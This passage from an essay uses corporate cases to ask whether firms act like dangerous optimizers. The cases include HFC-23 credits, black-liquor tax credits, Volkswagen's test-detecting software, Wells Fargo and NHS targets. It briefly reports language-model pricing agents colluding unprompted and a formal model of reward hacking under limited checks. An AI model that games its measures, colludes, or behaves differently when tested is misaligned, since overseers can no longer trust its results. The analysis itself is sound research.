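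The evidence from car rental is stronger because the firm tried an alternative to its usual policy. Cho and Rust (2010), in *The Flat Rental Puzzle*, studied a large rental company that charged the same for old cars as for new ones and sold its cars after about 2.7 years. New cars lose value quickly, so replacing them this often was expensive. Cho and Rust calculated that keeping cars about twice as long and discounting the older ones would raise profits by anywhere from at least 6% to over 140%, depending on the type of vehicle.

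The company feared that customers would switch from new cars to cheap old ones. It had once tried a 20% discount and dropped it because too many people chose the older cars. It had kept no records, so nobody could say whether total revenue had gone up or down. Cho and Rust persuaded an executive to try again. From January to May 2007, four rural branches offered up to 40% off cars more than two years old. Most customers already had other discounts, so the older cars were only 13% cheaper on average than the new ones. Revenue from new cars fell by 16%, but revenue from old cars quadrupled. Total revenue at the four branches was 12.4% higher than a year earlier, compared with 7.5% higher at six similar branches that kept the old prices.

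The company chose the branches itself, and the trial was too short to observe the savings from keeping cars longer, but those savings can be calculated with simple arithmetic. For one luxury model, replacement costs would fall from $11.54 a day to $6.84, so revenue would need to drop by more than 13% to cancel the gain. Cho and Rust thought Simon's satisficing might explain the case. The company was earning about 50% a year on its cars, and a manager with returns like that has little reason to look for more.

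Rust's *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018), a review of methods for planning a series of decisions, describes similar cases. A steel dealer could have made 12% to 29% more profit on various products by timing its purchases better. A firm that rented out construction machines made the opposite mistake to the car company, keeping its scissor lifts for seven years on average although they began losing money after six.

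### Practices the owners had not tried

The largest losses may come from methods a firm has never considered. In *Does Management Matter?* (2011), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on 28 textile plants owned by 17 Indian firms. Consultants spent a month at every plant diagnosing its problems. At randomly chosen plants, they stayed four more months to help introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording why machines broke down and keeping the factory floor tidy.

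In the 2013 version of the study, these practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes such trials, reports that defects fell by about a third, output rose by 9.4%, and annual profit by about $325,000. The same advice would have cost the firms roughly $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of information. Some owners hadn't heard of the practices, and others saw no need for quality control because their cloth was as good as their neighbours'. The consultants had offered free help to 66 firms, but only 17 agreed to commit the necessary time. Those that refused mostly said they didn't need the help or that it would take too much of senior managers' time.

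### Whether competition does the maximizing

The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman gave the standard reply to findings like these. Managers don't have to calculate the maximum, because competition removes firms that stray too far from it, and the survivors behave as if they had maximized. In a passage that Romer quotes, Friedman wrote that if businessmen didn't come close to maximizing returns, it was "unlikely that they would remain in business for long".

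Alchian himself recognized a gap in this argument in 1950. A firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. Firms compete only against each other, so competition can't eliminate a mistake they all make. Nearly every football team kicked too often. Most US car rental companies sold their cars even sooner than the one Cho and Rust studied. The Indian mill owners judged their quality against that of other local mills.

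Selection is also slow when the differences are small. Suppose some firms earn 12% a year and others 10%, all of them reinvest everything, and the better firms start with 1% of the industry's capital. The better firms would take about 255 years to reach half. With returns of 20% against 10%, they would take about 53 years. Imitation can be much faster, but in football it took more than a decade even though everyone could see the better strategy. Bloom and colleagues cite a study of US plants making simple products such as cement, block ice and white bread, in which the plants near the top were about twice as productive as those near the bottom.

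Competition was especially weak in India, where families owned the firms and the owners' limited time kept better-run firms from expanding and replacing the others. The experiment partly supports Friedman, because the improved practices led firms to open more plants within three years. The NFL is also an imperfect test of his argument, since a team that plays badly doesn't go out of business. Romer was relying on selection through competition for coaches' jobs.

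Some decisions come close to the maximum. Romer mentions studies of tennis serves and football penalty kicks in which researchers found no large departures from the best strategies. Players make these choices constantly and see the result at once. Romer's own study covered one type of decision, and he said it gave no evidence about whether the mistake was isolated. Researchers may also be more likely to study firms they suspect of making mistakes, so the four tests probably don't show how an average business decision turns out.

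Friedman's assumption may still be good enough for many economic predictions. A firm that earns 10% less than it could will probably still raise its prices when its costs rise. But the argument about AI concerns what an optimizer does to gain the last fraction of a percent, as the agent did when it built helpers to keep its cauldron full. Firms that only roughly resemble maximizers provide little evidence about that behavior.

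### Software that searches harder

If firms fall short of maximum profit because they calculate too little, computers should bring them closer to it, and in some industries they have. In the 1980s American Airlines began using software to decide how many seats to reserve for business travellers, who book late and pay more. Rust's review cites the company's report of a 5% rise in revenue, worth about $1.4 billion over three years. Hotels that used similar methods often gained 2% to 5%. Yet in 2018 Rust had trouble finding firms that used the planning methods he was reviewing. The chief risk officer of BlackRock, the asset manager, knew of no uses in his part of the company. The firms that did use them applied them to narrow decisions and let people override the results.

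Pricing software can also change whether a firm approaches its own maximum profit or a joint maximum with its competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, which may bring the stations closer to their joint maximum while making drivers worse off.

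Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found something similar in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In their simulated markets, language models that set prices for rival firms soon charged above competitive levels, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices rose. The models are now old and the markets were artificial, but better optimizers found a profitable result that competition law tries to prevent.

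### What weak optimization does to the test

A firm that optimizes weakly will be fairly mild whether strong optimizers are dangerous or safe. To the extent that firms are weak optimizers, then, their good behaviour is weak evidence either way. This undermines Grace's use of corporations as a counterexample, although she could still argue that AI systems will be weak optimizers too.

The four tests give that argument only limited support. The firms had missed profits through habit, ignorance, fear of blame and the effort of looking, none of which is inevitable. Outsiders with data and a few months found better options close to what the firms were already doing. A machine that could search with little effort, and had no reputation to protect, might find many more. These results count against the idea that optimizers soon run out of room to improve, at least near the point that ordinary firms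 have reached.

However, the options they found were harmless. Firms could keep their cars longer, sweep the factory floor and kick less often, and nobody found anything like the flooded workplace. But the first improvements on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's imaginary website were harmless too. Firms that still haven't made the easy gains provide no evidence about what happens after those gains are made.

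## How far firms and agencies go when rewarded by a measure

A company that misses easy profits in one part of its business can be ingenious in another, especially when a large reward depends on a single number. Five well-documented episodes since 2000 show some of what organizations do under such incentives. Makers of refrigerant sold carbon credits for destroying their own waste, and American paper mills claimed a fuel tax credit for something they had always done. Both groups mostly stayed within the law, but Volkswagen's engineers and sales staff at the bank Wells Fargo broke it. English hospitals and ambulance services, under orders to cut waiting times, falsified some records and used some legal loopholes, but they also treated patients much faster.

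### Waste that earned more than the product

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for Teflon, also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas. Climate negotiators counted a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on how much each warms the planet over a century. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Governments and companies in rich countries bought the credits and could then emit more themselves. A factory that destroyed a tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned 11,700 credits.

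Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, worked out what this was worth (the Clean Development Mechanism was the part of the treaty that issued the credits). A plant that made one tonne of refrigerant typically made about 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23 as well. With credits at €10 each,

0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits, and 351 × €10 = €3,510.

Destroying that much waste cost about €89. The refrigerant sold for about €1,600, less than half what the waste was worth. At the same price, the 81.8 million credits that 19 plants expected to earn each year would have sold for about €820 million, while destroying all the developing world's HFC-23 would have cost about $31 million. Most producers in rich countries were already destroying theirs without payment.

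China, which had most of the plants, taxed the credit revenue at 65%. After paying the tax and the cost of destruction, a plant still had about €1,140 left for each tonne of refrigerant.

A plant could earn more by making extra refrigerant, or by running its reactors less carefully so that each tonne of refrigerant came with more waste. The board that ran the scheme recognised this danger early. The American chemical company DuPont, which had cut its own waste rate to 1.3%, urged the board to pay for no more than that. Plant operators replied that their equipment couldn't match DuPont's. In 2005 the board compromised. It would pay for waste of up to 3%, or up to the plant's own lowest yearly rate between 2000 and 2004 if that was lower. It would pay only on as much refrigerant as the plant had made in its highest-output year of that period, and new plants couldn't join.

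Most plants then produced as much as they could earn credits for under these limits. In *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch compared 163 of the plants' mandatory monitoring reports. Eleven plants kept their waste rates at or just above the highest rate that earned credits, although rates had varied a good deal before the scheme. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

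The best evidence came from two plants whose waste rates fell when they had used up their allowance and ran for a while with no prospect of credits. One of them, in Changshu, China, averaged 1.1% over five months, according to *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, by the technical panel of the UN climate body (UNFCCC). The plant's lowest yearly rate before the scheme was 1.64%, so the board would issue credits for waste only up to that rate. If the plant could have run at 1.1% all along, about a third of its credits were for gas it didn't need to make.

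Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also concluded that the credit rules were the main factor in how much refrigerant the plants produced. The UN panel was more cautious. It counted twelve plants that stopped production on reaching their limit, but noted in its later report, UNFCCC's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, that they might have scheduled their annual maintenance for that time. Fourteen of 19 plants had their highest output in the last year that counted towards the limit, which they may have done to inflate the figure or only because demand was growing. The panel confirmed the campaigners' claims about particular plants and added that others had done the opposite.

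The board suspended the rules in 2010, as Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported, and later cut the maximum waste rate to 1%. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, argued that better limits wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Suppose a factory is profitable only with credits, and will emit 100 tonnes if the board refuses to pay and 1 tonne if it pays. Once the factory is running, a board that cares about emissions does better to pay, even if it knows that nobody would have built the factory without the scheme. The owner, who can foresee this, builds the factory. Calel showed that the board can't make a threat to refuse payment believable, even if the situation recurs many times.

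The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in the EU's carbon market from using HFC-23 credits to cover emissions from 2013 onwards. The Commission reasoned that the plants had already earned enough to pay for destroying the gas themselves.

In the same month, June 2011, two projects in Russia instead removed the 2005 limits they had been using, through new monitoring plans that applied the change back to January 2010. The projects belonged to a sister scheme that host countries largely supervised themselves. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) describe in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* how waste production immediately jumped to levels the plants had never reached. Most of the rise came from the plants making more waste per unit of product, and output of the product changed little. The plants did the same with a second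 greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Across these two projects and a third Russian one that never had limits, between 66% and 79% of the credits issued without safeguards were for gas that the plants would not otherwise have made. The auditing company that checked the figures raised no objection.

The Russian case is close to an experiment on outside checks, because the same plants behaved differently once the limits were gone. It also suggests that the limits worked better than their critics thought. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, estimated that twelve plants in China and Mexico received undeserved credits for about as much gas as they destroyed without credit. Their estimate assumes that the plants would have kept growing without the scheme, which is hard to reconcile with the dozen that stopped at their limit. But if the estimate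 is right, the scheme's buyers paid far too much for a reduction in emissions that was mostly real.

Opponents of the subsidy said that China had threatened to release all its HFC-23 unless the EU lifted its ban, according to PR Newswire's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*. By the end of 2014, plants were reporting no destruction under the scheme, but atmospheric measurements suggest that many were still destroying the gas. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* puts emissions that year at 14,500 tonnes. They should have been about 20,800 tonnes if developing countries had destroyed none of the gas, and about 11,800 if they had destroyed as much as at the peak. If these figures are right, plants were still destroying about 70% as much as at the peak, without receiving credits.

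Since 2020 an amendment to another treaty, the Montreal Protocol, has required countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible, and they report that they do. But the reported figures have become a poor guide to what plants release. Emissions in 2023 were 14,000 tonnes, five times what countries had reported for 2021, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. UNEP's *SAP Report on HFC 23* gives reported refrigerant production for 2023 as 1,175,000 tonnes, so emissions were about 1.2% of output. Plants would emit that much if they all ran nearly as cleanly as Changshu at its best and destroyed none of their HFC-23. They probably make more than that and destroy some of it.

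### Diesel in the boiler

Paper mills cook wood in chemicals to free the fibres, which leaves an energy-rich sludge called black liquor. Mills have burned it for power since the 1930s. In 2007 the US Congress expanded a tax credit that paid firms 50 cents a gallon to blend alternative fuels with fossil fuels such as diesel. The Sun Journal reported that officials had expected it to cost $61 million a year.

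Black liquor counted as an alternative fuel, but the tax credit was for mixtures and the mills were burning it unmixed, so they added diesel. Tax guidance required only 0.1% ordinary fuel, or one gallon of diesel in a thousand gallons of mixture. If that gallon cost $2.50, the mill collected about $500 for adding it. One company received $71 million for a single month, more than the estimate for the whole country for a year, according to IISD's *U.S. renewable energy tax credit pays pulp and paper mills*. First-quarter profit at International Paper, a large producer, rose by 93%, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Paper Makers Reaping Rewards of "Black Liquor" Tax Credit*.

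All this was legal, the tax authorities had approved it, and the companies did not hide it. In an article reproduced in Culture Change's *Critical Comment*, Ann Wrobleski, International Paper's vice president for government relations, answered "It is what it is" when a reporter asked whether it was odd to start adding diesel to collect a green subsidy.

Reporters, stock analysts and foreign competitors publicized the payments in early 2009. That June, the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Comments on the Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit* (2009) invited responses to a proposal to exclude black liquor from the credit, and ProPublica's *H.R.2967* (2009) shows that a House member introduced a bill to do the same. Neither became law that year, and the mills kept collecting. According to Recycling Today's account of a complaint from the European paper industry, they had received about $4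 billion and could expect $7 billion to $8 billion by the end of 2009. Dead Tree Edition's *Black Liquor Bonanza* (2009) reported that mills were running at full capacity, partly because of the subsidy, and that some seemed to be getting more black liquor than usual out of their wood.

The credit for black liquor lapsed at the end of 2009, but Congress had created a separate credit of $1.01 a gallon for fuel made from plant fibre, which didn't require any diesel. In March 2010 Congress excluded black liquor produced from 2010 onward. In June, according to Dead Tree Edition's *IRS Brings Son of Black Liquor Back* (2010), the IRS ruled that liquor from 2009 still qualified, contradicting earlier guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency. A mill couldn't claim both credits for the same gallon, but the blog put the possible cost at over $10 billion. The Society of Environmental Journalists'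 *Paper Industry Profits from 'Black Liquor' Tax Credits* reported that companies were using the second credit to cut their tax bills for 2010 and later years by hundreds of millions of dollars.

This is one of the clearest examples in business history of a nearest unblocked strategy. The mills burned the same liquid in the same boilers but claimed under a different section of the tax code. They didn't need much ingenuity, because tax advisers could see from the definitions in two laws that a substance their clients already had would fit both.

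### A car that recognized the test

American regulators limited diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile and tested them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen's diesels contained software that recognized the pattern and switched the exhaust controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, which reduced wear on the equipment and saved drivers trouble. The EPA announced in September 2015 that emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

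The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that uncovered this, had expected to find clean cars and wanted to show European governments that diesels could meet strict American limits. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars on the road with measuring equipment on board. A BMW mostly kept within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both passed the laboratory test on rollers.

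After the engineers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested some updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen acknowledged in the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea that its engineers had also been improving the deception. They had programmed the software to detect tests using the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. They installed this change in customers' cars while telling regulators that the update would reduce emissions.

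German regulators made Volkswagen remove the test recognition from its cars, but the approved replacement software ran one of the main exhaust controls at full strength only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Volkswagen said this protected the engine. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the software was another illegal device, since much of Europe is colder than 15°C for much of the year. A more general fix, testing cars on the open road, has worked better. Software has much more difficulty telling a road test from an ordinary drive. New models have had to pass such a test since 2017, and emissions from new diesels have fallen a long way.

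Unlike the paper mills, Volkswagen was dishonest, and it used a trick that regulators had already anticipated. American rules had prohibited such "defeat devices" for decades, and in 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled claims over similar software at a cost of about $1 billion. The engineers were ingenious in how they cheated, but cheating on a test is a very old idea and wouldn't have astonished the people who wrote the rule. The harm was serious but limited. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution from the American cars had caused about 59 early deaths.

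### Eight products per customer

Wells Fargo told investors that it sold more products per customer than other banks did, and it wanted to raise its average to eight per household. Branch workers had daily sales targets and could lose their jobs for missing them.

Many workers opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. They signed people up for credit cards and invented email addresses for online banking. An account counted towards a bonus only if it had money in it, so some workers briefly moved a customer's money into the new account and then moved it back. Others changed customers' phone numbers on file, which kept the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and two other authorities fined the bank $185 million over about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 card applications that customers might not have authorized. A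 later review raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts.

The first review found only about $2.6 million in fees to refund, or a little over a dollar per account. Most of the fake accounts were worthless to the bank. In this case the company was the careless designer. It had chosen a measure that rose with profit when customers wanted more products, and its workers found a way to raise the measure without raising profit. Senior managers and shareholders gained for a while, because investors took the sales figures as a sign of growth. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations into the fake accounts and what it had told investors about its sales.

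Workers had complained internally for years. In 2013, after the bank fired some of them for cheating, E. Scott Reckard of the *Los Angeles Times* interviewed dozens of workers and published their stories. The city attorney of Los Angeles sued, and federal regulators followed. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years but kept the targets that made cheating attractive.

In October 2016 the bank dropped its sales targets. New current accounts that month were 44% below the year before, although the scandal must have driven some customers away. Other abuses at the bank came to light later, including car insurance that borrowers didn't need, but they had begun before 2016 and so weren't a response to the change. There is no clear sign that employees found a new way to fake sales, and they had no obvious reason to look for one once the bank stopped paying them for sales.

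### Waiting times in England

Around 2000, the British government set waiting-time targets for the English health service. It published ratings of hospitals and ambulance services, and the chief executive of a failing one could be dismissed. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined what happened under this regime, which critics called "targets and terror".

Much of the change was what the government wanted. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in the spring of 2004, after the target came in. Waits for planned operations also fell, and did so faster than in Scotland, which had a similar health service without the same pressure.

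Some of the reported improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. The services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. In 2001 the National Audit Office had already found that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

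Hospitals also responded in ways that broke no rule. When the government announced that it would judge emergency departments on one week in March 2003, many hospitals brought in extra staff for that week or cancelled operations to free beds. The government then began measuring all year round. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock started only when patients came inside. Under a later definition, the clock starts at most 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives.

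The worst documented harm came from delays to care that no target covered. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments for existing ones. Staff reports showed that 25 people lost some of their sight over two years as a result, and doctors thought the real number was higher. Follow-up appointments were a clear example of Russell's neglected variable, because they took up some of the hospital's limited appointment time but didn't count toward its target. The hospital could meet the target this way without anyone falsifying anything or intending harm.

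In a milder case, family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and some met it by refusing to book anyone further ahead. During the 2005 election campaign, a woman in the audience of a live television programme told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that she couldn't make an appointment for the following week, and he seemed not to have known this was happening.

The four-hour target did distort treatment. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that doctors admitted more patients to hospital when the deadline was near. But they estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%, apparently because doctors treated them sooner. A crude measure can therefore lead to a good deal of gaming and still save lives, which supports Garrabrant's point that an option with a high proxy score is often fairly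 good.

In 2010 a new government relaxed the four-hour standard from 98% of patients to 95% and abolished the 48-hour target. Hospitals as a group last met the 95% standard in 2015, and in the early 2020s more than a quarter of patients waited longer than four hours. Demand and budgets also changed, so the longer waits can't be attributed entirely to the weaker target.

### How far they went

The first section's five questions give different answers for the five cases.

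| Case | Did the score rise? | Did the purpose fail? | Was it far from what the rule's authors pictured? | Did another loophole open? | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 | Yes | In Russia, mostly; elsewhere, partly | No; the board foresaw it | Partly; plants worked up to the new limits | Global, but small |
| Black liquor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Billions in public money |
| Volkswagen | Yes | Yes | No; the law already banned it | Yes | Society-wide |
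| Wells Fargo | Yes | Yes | No | Not clearly | One bank's customers |
| English targets | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Local, sometimes grave |

The measured score rose in every case, but organizations that ignore a measure don't become the subject of inquiry reports, so famous cases can't show how common such behaviour is. Some of these cases do show how many organizations or people under the same pressure gave in to it. Eleven of the 17 refrigerant plants with credits kept their waste at the most profitable level. About a third of ambulance services altered their times. Wells Fargo dismissed 5,300 people, about 1% of its branch workforce a year, although that counts only those it caught. These shares differ too much to be summarized as a single rate, and all of them come from places where the reward was unusually large or the threat unusually serious. There are presumably also cases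 that nobody has discovered, since Volkswagen's software ran for six years before anyone outside the company found it.

People with ordinary means caught all five, using monitoring reports, an exhaust analyser in the back of a car, interviews with bank clerks, or a question to the prime minister. Most of the tricks were easy to understand once somebody looked. Volkswagen's was the hardest to find, but three cars and a modest research grant were enough to expose the discrepancy.

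The Russian plants went furthest from what was intended. The credits were meant to reduce greenhouse gases, but the plants made more of two of the most powerful ones so they could be paid to destroy them. The paper mills come next, because they added fossil fuel to a renewable fuel to earn a subsidy for replacing fossil fuel. Both did nearly the opposite of what the money was for, as an AI with a badly written goal might.

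But they got there by small steps. The plants adjusted their reactors and the mills added some diesel. None of them did anything like what the agent in Yudkowsky's story did when it built a crowd of machines to get around a limit on what it could carry. The refrigerant makers also had a more extreme option. Carbon Market Watch pointed out that credits were usually worth more than the refrigerant cost to make, so a plant with no customers could have profited by making refrigerant, collecting the credits for its waste and releasing the refrigerant into the air. The 2005 limits would have allowed this up to a plant's old output. Yet two plants produced less than their limit for several years and left the money unclaimed. Carbon Market Watch did not know whether their managers had missed the opportunity or had decided against taking it.

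## What holds firms and agencies back

A more capable optimizer than the two refrigerant plants would be less likely to overlook unclaimed money, so it matters a lot why organizations turn such chances down. Some people credit law and regulation, and think companies would behave far worse without inspectors and courts. Others think most of the restraint comes earlier, from how firms pay their staff, their need to keep a good reputation, and employees who would refuse to do certain things even if nobody could catch them.

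### Weak bonuses

Most employees earn a salary that barely depends on any measure of their results. This puzzled economists, because pay that rises with results should make people work harder. The usual explanation was that employees dislike risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered another explanation, that most jobs consist of several tasks and a reward for one draws attention away from the rest.

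One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests didn't measure. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends 10 hours a week on tested skills and 10 on untested ones. If she adds x hours to the first and y hours to the second, the change costs her, in dollars' worth of effort,

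½(x² + xy + y²).

The xy term means more work on one task makes the other more tiring. The school now offers a bonus of b dollars for each extra hour's worth of test results. She does best for herself by choosing x = 4b/3 and y = −2b/3, so every dollar of bonus adds 80 minutes of test preparation and removes 40 minutes of everything else. The last two columns below give the value of a week's teaching minus the cost of her extra effort, assuming an hour on tested skills is worth $6 to the school.

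| Bonus per hour | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Net value if an untested hour is worth $6 | Net value if an untested hour is worth $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $120 | $180 |
| $3 | 14 | 8 | $126 | $174 |
| $6 | 18 | 6 | $120 | $156 |
| $15 | 30 | 0 | $30 | $30 |

If an untested hour is worth $6, the best bonus is $3, and paying the full $6 is no better than paying nothing. If it is worth $12, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate. At $15 she works 50% longer and spends no time on the untested skills.

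The best bonus in this example is the value of a tested hour minus half the value of an untested one. If that is negative, the school would ideally penalize high scores. But a teacher can always get low scores without effort, so in practice the school would pay no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a starker result about home renovation. Suppose a builder doesn't mind how they split their time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, and working carefully, which the homeowner can't. Then even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes the builder put all their effort into finishing on schedule. If careless work is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract pays a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof depends on people doing some good work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed because many people enjoy their jobs up to a point.

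Fast-food restaurants fit the model. In the studies they cite, people who ran a McDonald's or Burger King as franchisees kept at least 90% of its sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant because they gain from its long-term value. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a strong sales bonus might lead them to let the restaurant run down. The pattern could have other causes, but it is hard to explain if companies just want managers to push sales as hard as possible.

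So a profit-seeking firm may choose, without outside pressure, to employ people who don't search very hard for ways to raise a number. However, owners weaken a bonus only to protect things they value themselves. The school cares about curiosity, but a chemical company loses nothing from a polluted river unless somebody makes it pay, so it has no reason to weaken a production bonus to protect the river. Owners and ministers also misjudge what a bonus or target will do, as they did at Wells Fargo and in the English health service.

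Public agencies often can't measure what matters most in their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that employers in this position should rely on restrictions instead of rewards. A salesperson on commission can run personal errands during the day, because the commission is reason enough to get back to selling. An official on a fixed salary has no such reason, so the employer forbids the errands. Some red tape may therefore substitute for bonuses.

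The same reasoning applies to the rewards that developers use to train AI. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less strongly than they could, because a strong reward for speed would outweigh the weaker, less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this formally. An AI agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and its developers can check only some of them. Wang and Huang proved that the agent will always put too little effort into the unchecked aspects. The shortfall can be small, though. In their model, an agent driven 5% by the checks and 95% by what its developers really want gives unchecked aspects 95% of the weight they deserve.

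Their second result concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 things to check and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. Developers who can manage five checks per tool would cover 91% of the list with 10 tools and 10% with 100. A growing company has the same problem with its departments, which may be another reason to pay salaries and rely on people's judgement.

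### Penalties

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, began from the observation that nobody can take obedience to the law for granted, which is why societies spend money on preventing offences and catching offenders. His approach treats breaking the law as a decision with costs and benefits. If an offence brings a gain g, the chance of detection is p and the penalty is F, the expected profit is

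g − pF,

so someone who cares only about money will offend whenever g is greater than pF.

Suppose a company can save $10 million by dumping its waste. If inspectors catch one offender in three, a fine of more than $30 million will deter it. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Raising fines is cheaper than hiring inspectors, but a company can't lose more than it has. If this one is worth $100 million, no fine will deter it when inspectors catch only one offender in twenty.

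The formula also assumes that whoever gains from the offence pays the penalty. In a large company, the manager who orders the dumping may collect a bonus and leave before the company is fined, and the shareholders who pay the fine may have known nothing about it. When a public agency is fined, taxpayers pay. Governments therefore also threaten individuals with prison or dismissal.

Detection is hard to measure because nobody can count the offences that stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to measure it for fraud against investors. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had checked the accounts of about a fifth of large US companies. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched the clients' affairs for similar fraud.

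Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny of those clients exposed every fraud. Under those assumptions, if fraud came to light at, for example, 3% of Andersen's clients and 1% of other companies, the normal detection rate would be one in three. Their best estimate of the rate was also one in three, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

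The first assumption looks reasonable, because Andersen's former clients were about as likely to be caught as other firms between 2004 and 2006, once the scrutiny had faded. The second is probably false, since even a determined auditor misses some frauds, but if so, the true detection rate is lower than the estimate. The estimate also depends on the definition of fraud. It ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors uncovered, of which there were only 21, to 52% for cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

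Dyck and colleagues estimated from these figures that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. They also estimated that about 41% misstate their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical error, and that the fraud costs 1.6% of the companies' market value, or $830 billion in 2021. All of this fraud is alleged, since companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict could establish whether the executives meant to deceive.

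Securities fraud usually deceives a company's own investors, so it mostly shows that managers can often evade the people who are supposed to control them (the agency problem). It is weaker evidence about the rate at which companies get away with harming outsiders, which could be higher or lower.

Evidence on whether penalties deter companies is weak. Schell-Busey et al. (2016), in *What Works?*, combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. Laws and punishments had no significant effect on companies when authorities used them alone. Regulatory policy had some effect, though not in every type of study, and only combinations of measures deterred offending consistently. Several of the same researchers later argued that pooling such studies is problematic because "corporate crime" means such different things in each (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018, *Using meta-analysis under conditions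 of definitional ambiguity*).

### Who exposes fraud

An offence can be punished only if somebody discovers it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who exposed it. For Enron, they credited a reporter at the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember as the whistleblower.

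The SEC exposed 7% of the frauds and auditors 10%. Employees exposed 17%, as many as the SEC and auditors combined, although catching fraud wasn't their job. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, though the regulators had no special responsibility for financial markets. Shareholders exposed only 3%. The employee figure may be too low, because some journalists may have acted on secret tips from employees.

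Many employees came across the fraud in the course of their work, so discovering it took little effort, but reporting it put their jobs at risk. In 82% of the cases where an employee came forward by name, that person reported being fired, pushed into resigning or losing responsibilities. Nearly half the employees who exposed a fraud did so anonymously. Several said afterwards that they wouldn't do it again.

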